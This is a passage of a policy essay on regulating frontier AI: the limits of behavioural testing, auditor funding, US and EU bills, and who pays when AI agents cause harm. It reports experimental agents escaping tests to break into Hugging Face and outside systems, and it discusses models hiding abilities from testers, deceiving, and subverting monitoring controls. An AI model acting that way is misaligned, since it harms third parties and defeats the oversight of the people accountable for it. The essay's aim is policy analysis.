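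The best reply is that tests can still reveal danger. If an agent breaks into a well-defended network during a test, officials know that it can do so, whatever its aims and however many other tests it passed. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, and consider them often adequate for measuring bias or reliability under specified conditions. They object to using the tests as proof that a model has no hidden aims or will not deceive anyone.

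The laws also demand less than the paper's title suggests. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary, but not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu say they are judging what outsiders could verify, not what would satisfy a court. They checked the original text of only four of the 21 laws and other documents they compared, and they wrongly suggest that SB 53 dropped civil penalties. Their warning is still useful because politicians and customers may well mistake a completed assessment for proof of safety.

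They also want testers to look inside models. In one experiment they cite, a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. False alarms would still be a serious problem if deception were rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then in a million responses the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. It could help investigators decide where to look, but it could not settle whether a model was safe.

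Outside testers also seldom have the access that such methods require. Seth and Sankarapu propose voluntary trials in which testers combine several kinds of internal evidence and publish the result even if the developer's claim fails. They think this is practical now for fairly small models, but that some of the evidence they want isn't yet practical to collect on the largest ones. They also want laws to distinguish claims that tests can support from claims they can't, which a legislature could do immediately at almost no cost.

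### Testing before release can be too late

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models, so a test of the finished product could not have prevented the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point and adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place a model runs. Apollo does this kind of evaluation and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the summer's incidents support it.

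METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. A law could require a similar inspection every few months, or whenever a developer first gave a new model wide access to its own systems. Developers would then be unable to avoid scrutiny by keeping a model unreleased.

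More testing could also cause more accidents, since an AISI test and a mistake by a testing vendor led to some of this year's incidents. Any law that required dangerous tests should set rules for the testers, such as keeping tests off the live internet, using invented targets and having a person who can stop the test at once.

However, strict containment makes a test less realistic, and a model may recognise a sealed network full of fake companies as a test. Testers can partly avoid this problem by examining records of real work. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models tried to subvert controls during internal use, which looks less like a test. This method needs good records, and it finds harmful behaviour only after it has happened.

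### Who would do the work, and who would pay

A general audit requirement would need more qualified auditors than exist now. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the six companies in the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories should normally have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, but they can go without if they search early and find nobody qualified. This exception is sensible for now, but it gives companies little reason to search hard.

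Large consultancies could supply staff quickly. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate and that the money should come from a shared fund or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

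An auditor that wants to keep a rich client has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR avoids this problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply the access and computing power it needs. But a non-profit that relies on donations probably couldn't inspect every frontier developer every year.

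A legislature could instead charge developers a fee based on their revenue and have a public agency assign the auditors. The companies would still pay, but they could not dismiss an auditor over an unwelcome report. The agency would need enough technical knowledge to choose well, and it could itself become too close to the industry.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a cheaper measure, a legal "safe harbour" for outside evaluators. A university researcher who found a flaw while testing a public model in good faith could then publish it without fear that the company would sue them or close their account. More people would look for problems, but the measure would do little about models that the public can't use.

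### Proposals in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Within about a year, the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

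The bill would require developers to take part in a testing programme but not to pass a test, so it is not a full licensing scheme. It has not become law. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, though its sponsors could then reintroduce it.

The Senate draft that stalled in September 2026 was stronger in one respect, because it would have let the federal government block an unsafe model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would limit state rules, which could prevent other states from copying Illinois's audits.

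A power to block models suits testing better than a licensing system does, because tests are better at revealing dangers than at showing that a model is safe. To license a model, officials would have to certify it as safe enough, often only because tests had found nothing wrong. A power to block would let them act on a demonstrated danger. For example, if testers showed that a model could shut down a water system, the developer would have to convince officials before release that its safeguards would prevent this. If the tests found nothing, the developer could release the model but could not advertise it as government-approved.

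This approach would let some dangerous models through, including any that hid their abilities from the testers. Someone who thinks a single mistake could kill millions might still prefer to require a licence, despite the delays and the unreliable tests. The power to block would also need a firm deadline, because if officials could take as long as they liked to decide whether a test result was alarming, developers would in effect need a licence anyway.

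## Who should pay when AI causes harm?

If a developer's agent breaks into someone else's system during a test, the developer should pay, and the victim shouldn't have to prove the developer was careless. When a criminal uses a model to commit fraud, the criminal should pay, and the developer should pay part of the damages only if its safeguards were poor. American law does not clearly produce either result today. Neither rule would fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the responsible company is worth.

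The Trump administration wants to rely on liability for much of what others would handle through testing and reporting rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable was "the best way to guarantee safety", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Whether he is right depends on what a victim has to prove.

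### Three standards

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In a product liability claim, the victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, its design or inadequate warnings. Many American courts also expect a victim who challenges a design to identify a safer one that the maker could reasonably have used, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence.

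Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. American courts have long applied this standard to blasting and to keeping wild animals. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that a developer might be like a tiger's owner who put no lock on the cage. He was describing carelessness, but under the traditional rule the owner usually pays even if the cage was locked.

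| Standard | Agent breaks in during a company test | Criminal uses a model for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible, if the victim can find out what went wrong in the test | Difficult, because the criminal's own decision comes between the developer and the victim |
| Product liability | Weak if the developer never sold the model | Possible if a court treats a missing safeguard as a design defect |
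| Strict liability | Strong, but a court or legislature would first have to extend the standard to AI agents | Would make developers pay even for crimes they took care to prevent |

### The break-in

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July attack, it would have good evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI had turned off safeguards and its staff had treated warning signs as minor faults. OpenAI could reply that nobody had foreseen such an attack. That defense weakens each time an agent escapes, because repeated break-ins make the next one easier to call foreseeable, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out.

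The type of damage could be a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face had to spend money investigating and repairing its systems, but American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, with exceptions that vary by state. Even a victim who convinces a court that the developer was careless could recover very little.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Srinivasan (2026). Victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

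Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, so courts won't settle these questions in its case unless the company changes its mind.

The case for strict liability is good here. The developer decides to run the test, controls the environment, keeps the logs and benefits from the results. The victim may not know the test is happening. A developer could fairly object that some victims leave obvious holes in their security. Weak security does not give anyone permission to enter a system, but a court could reduce the payment in such cases.

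### The fraud

Suppose a criminal clones a young man's voice and uses it to persuade the man's mother to send $15,000. She can sue the criminal only if the police find him, and he may have spent the money by then. Her lawyer will therefore consider suing the company that made the voice model.

Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between an earlier mistake and the harm, unless the defendant should have expected the crime and guarded against it. Voice-cloning fraud is easy to expect, but it is much harder to show that a particular safeguard would have protected this mother, because the criminal might have switched to another model within minutes.

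She could also argue that the developer helped the criminal. That is hard to establish in criminal law, where, according to Just Security, an accomplice must consciously take part in the wrongdoing and not merely know about it. A developer does not become an accomplice just by knowing that some of its millions of customers are fraudsters.

Negligence is a sensible standard for these cases. A company that sells voice cloning without checking for consent, ignores complaints and leaves criminals' accounts open should expect to pay, but a company that took reasonable precautions with a general-purpose model should not. Strict liability would treat both companies alike, and it would be especially hard on developers of open models, who can't close a criminal's account.

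Britain's rule that banks must refund most victims of transfer fraud would help the mother more than any of these claims, because it does not require anyone to trace the model.

### Can the hacking law reach a developer?

Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), assumes that a human intended the break-in. No one at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have asked an agent to attack a real outside organisation.

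At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment that contained a confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors still have a problem because Justice Department policy requires them to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands.

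Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an accident could say it did not know what its agents could do. He thinks that after several break-ins, another one is at least "knowing".

Kajunju's argument uses the word too broadly. A developer that runs 10,000 tests may know that one of them will probably go wrong without knowing which, or whose system the agent will enter. That looks more like recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says a company would have to be at least reckless, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). Kajunju's argument would be stronger against a company that repeated a test unchanged after an agent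 had escaped from it.

*United States v. Morris*, cited in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), offers prosecutors some help. In 1988, Morris, a student, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside a test environment. Prosecutors would therefore find intent to gain unauthorised access the hardest point to prove, and the precedent helps least there.

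A more recent decision confirms that courts will look for a responsible person or company. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarizes the federal appeals court's ruling as meaning that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law, but "you might". The software therefore can't be held responsible, but the ruling does not establish what the developer must have intended to be held responsible instead.

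The CFAA also lets some victims sue for their losses. They must still show that the defendant violated the statute, so proving intent is a problem in civil cases too. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears an agent could do something that would send a person to prison, and that nobody would be responsible under current law. That is a fair description of criminal law, but it slightly overstates the gap in civil law, because negligence claims do not require intent.

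Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the statute through their AI Agent Accountability Act. According to a Chinese-language account by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make an operator liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims, and state attorneys general could prosecute them too.

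"Should have known" is a normal standard for making a company pay, but a low one for sending executives to prison, which Murphy says could happen. Almost every frontier model can now hack, so in practice a criminal trial would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by using the bill's developer test for civil claims and requiring recklessness for crimes.

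### What the FTC could do

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving criminal intent, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, says the humans who operate "rogue" AI are accountable for it, according to Bolt (2026) in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*.

A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An agent that stole customers' records would fit this definition fairly well, but one that copied test answers from a company's server might not, because the FTC would have to identify consumers who were injured. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order. The order could improve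 a developer's security for years, but it would not necessarily compensate the victim.

Ferguson has been more cautious about developers whose customers do the harm. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls Ferguson's warning that penalising the maker of a multipurpose tool for other people's deception would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation. The commission set the order aside in December 2025. Ferguson's two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers chose to deceive people, whereas nobody outside OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. They suggest that the FTC under Ferguson would be more willing to act on the break-in than on the cloned voice.

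### The Public Citizen suit

Some plaintiffs want a court to stop advanced AI development rather than make companies pay for the harm it causes. On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

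California's unfair competition law partly fits this aim because private plaintiffs can win an injunction or the return of their money, but not damages. However, they generally must have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. The state's attorney general does not need to show such a loss, so this requirement does not apply to California's own suit against OpenAI.

The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but weaker evidence that building the models is unlawful, particularly since California has passed a law that lets developers continue if they publish and follow a safety framework. A judge may well leave the question of a general halt to the legislature. The case could still bring out useful documents if it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

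### How contracts move the cost

Developers and deployers can agree in advance how to divide the cost of accidents, and the software supplier usually writes the contract. In a typical contract, the supplier promises little about performance and caps what it will pay, often at about a year's fees. The customer may also agree to indemnify the supplier, which means covering the supplier's losses if somebody else sues.

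Suppose a shop pays $6,000 a year for an AI agent, which deletes records worth $200,000. If the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the shop can recover at most $6,000. If the agent instead damages a neighbouring company's server, that company can sue both the developer and the shop, because it never signed the contract. But if the developer has to pay, the contract's indemnity clause may let it recover the money from the shop.

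A large bank can negotiate better terms, but a small shop normally has to accept what it is offered. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce very one-sided terms, though less readily for businesses than for consumers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

The deployer should bear some of the cost. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a shop that lets an agent delete every record has made its own mistake, and courts may also examine how carefully a company chose its AI supplier. Lawfare gives the similar example of a doctor who uses an AI tool knowing its error rate. But it adds that AI's complexity makes it hard for anyone except the developer to find or fix a defect. A contract that moves the whole cost to the deployer therefore gives the developer less reason to fix the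 model.

### Europe's new product law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim won't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law (*Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*). It applies to products that reach the market after that day.

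The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, or its link to the harm, once the victim has shown that it is likely. This should help people injured by AI systems, who will rarely be able to explain what happened inside the model.

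The directive defines products widely, but it would not help in either of the two cases above. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company and because OpenAI had not put the experimental agents on the market. The mother could not claim because she lost only money. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its business data, would also have to seek compensation another way.

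Those victims have to use each country's ordinary fault-based rules, which differ. French law in principle compensates any kind of loss caused by someone's fault, while German law generally protects listed interests such as health and property, which makes purely financial losses harder to recover. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

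The break-ins have revived the argument over who should pay. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers the gaps in a discussion with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, who argues for a new European approach to liability. One question is who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product goes on sale.

The AI Act applies directly, but a directive depends on each member state passing its own law. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't use the directive against a private company and must rely on the old product law until the national parliament acts. Makers normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may, under certain conditions, remove that defence for particular products. The defence could be valuable to AI developers, who often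 can't explain why a model misbehaved.

### Proposals for new liability rules

| Proposal | When a company would have to pay | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Its AI product caused harm because, for example, it failed to take reasonable care | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Its agent hacked someone and it lacked reasonable safeguards | Announced by its Senate sponsors, October 2026 |
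| Representative Lori Trahan's draft | Its AI caused harm, even if it took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| Ohm's strict liability | An AI-related cyber incident caused serious injury or death | Recommendation to Congress |
| Presumption of care | It was careless despite having passed an outside check | Proposal by the think tank Fathom |

The AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would create a federal right to bring product liability claims over AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Its main benefit would be to settle whether software is a product. It would help less with proof, because a victim who alleges a lack of care must still show what careful developers do. Critics think the bill goes too far, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's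 bills would set back American AI and the economy.

Other opponents think judges can manage without Congress. The International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* argues that the old rules of property and contract adapt well, whereas laws written for one technology prove brittle. Ohm made a similar point at the September hearing when he praised the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. But he also asked Congress for strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so he evidently thinks the common law is a good base but not enough on its own.

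LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would limit strict liability to serious physical injury and death. For other losses from an agent's cyberattack, he suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA. The limit protects developers from many claims over small errors, but it also means strict liability would not cover any of the break-ins described so far. A second strict liability rule could cover agents that enter a third party's system without permission. It would be narrow enough for companies to understand, and it would not make them pay for fraud their customers commit.

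Fathom's proposal addresses the opposite worry, that companies don't know what courts will expect of them. Fathom's Shana Mansbach described it at a February 2026 panel, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). Governments would authorise independent bodies to check AI systems against goals such as child safety and controllability. If a system passed, courts would presume that the company had met a heightened standard of care, and a victim would need evidence to overturn that presumption.

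This would reward companies for inviting scrutiny, and it could lead to clearer standards. But a company could gain legal protection by passing a test that missed the problem, and tests can easily miss problems when models recognise that they are being tested. The presumption should therefore cover only the version and uses that the outside body checked, and it should end if the company turns off safeguards. With these limits, it would not have protected OpenAI in July unless someone had checked the research environment as well as the public product.

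### When the harm is larger than the company

All these proposals assume that the company can pay. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year. But the firm can't lose more than the $1 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. The other $490 million falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government helps them.

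Now suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and halves the risk. It prevents $250 million of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But it reduces the firm's own expected loss by only $5 million, so a firm that considers only money won't buy it. Strict liability doesn't change that, because the firm already expects to lose everything if the disaster happens.

Compulsory insurance could give the firm a strong reason to buy the safety measure. If the law required cover for the full $50 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $500 million a year, and the safety measure would reduce that premium by about $250 million. But even the lower premium would be a quarter of the firm's value every year. Unless the activity was extremely profitable, the firm would have to reduce the risk much further or stop. That might be the right result, but an insurance company would in effect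 be deciding whether to license the technology.

If the law required only $1 billion of cover, the premium would be about $10 million and $49 billion of the possible harm would remain uninsured. A modest insurance requirement does little about catastrophes, but it is still good for ordinary accidents because it ensures that a small company can pay for damage such as a deleted database.

Insurers aren't ready to sell the larger policy anyway. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that don't mention it and whose premiums don't account for it. Some insurers have started to exclude it. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once, which is much harder for an insurer to survive than claims spread over time.

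Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they share incident data and develop common standards. For the largest disasters, they suggest other arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers it covers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government support. The US has for decades covered nuclear power through a combination of private insurance and a shared industry fund. A government guarantee would need a fee that rises with the risk, because a free guarantee would give the firm in the example even less reason to be careful.

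Courts could also close part of the gap by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, as Weil has proposed. A company would then pay for the risk it took while it could still afford to. This works only if a smaller accident happens before a catastrophe does.

The example is therefore a good argument for rules that apply before harm occurs, such as compulsory testing and a power to block a dangerous model. It also shows a problem with exempting smaller developers from such rules. A company worth $2 trillion could lose the whole $50 billion, so liability gives it a proper incentive to prevent harm. Liability deters a start-up much less, yet California and New York exempt developers with revenue below $500 million from most or all of their safety rules.

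### Cause, research and evidence

Opponents of wider liability say victims often couldn't prove what caused the harm. An agent might use one company's model and another's software, and exploit a flaw in a third company's server. Srinivasan points out that most thinking about liability assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, which doesn't hold when several agents interact. He wants policymakers to require systems that trace who did what. Courts can also hold several companies jointly liable, so that the victim collects the full amount from one of them and the companies divide the cost among themselves. That is hard on a wealthy company with a small share of the blame, but it is better than leaving the victim with nothing because each company can blame another.

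Liability might also discourage useful research. A non-profit evaluator with thirty staff could not survive one large claim over a dangerous test. A strict liability rule for break-ins would still not affect properly sealed tests, because the evaluator would owe nothing if no outsider was harmed. For tests that need some contact with the real world, the developer could agree to cover the evaluator's liability, since it has far more money and gets a safer product. Some small laboratories would probably do less research under such a rule, but it is hard to see why strangers should bear the risk of an experiment that a laboratory can't afford to contain or insure.

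The most difficult objection is that companies that expect lawsuits may keep fewer records, avoid searching their logs or tell staff not to put worries in writing. Protecting incident reports that are filed promptly would help with honest companies. For the others, a legislature could copy the EU's approach and let courts presume that any evidence a company fails to produce would have counted against it. For example, a developer might have to keep its agents' logs for three years. If it could not produce them when a victim sued, the court would presume that its agent had caused the damage. Any developer that believed it had done nothing wrong would then find it cheaper to keep the logs.
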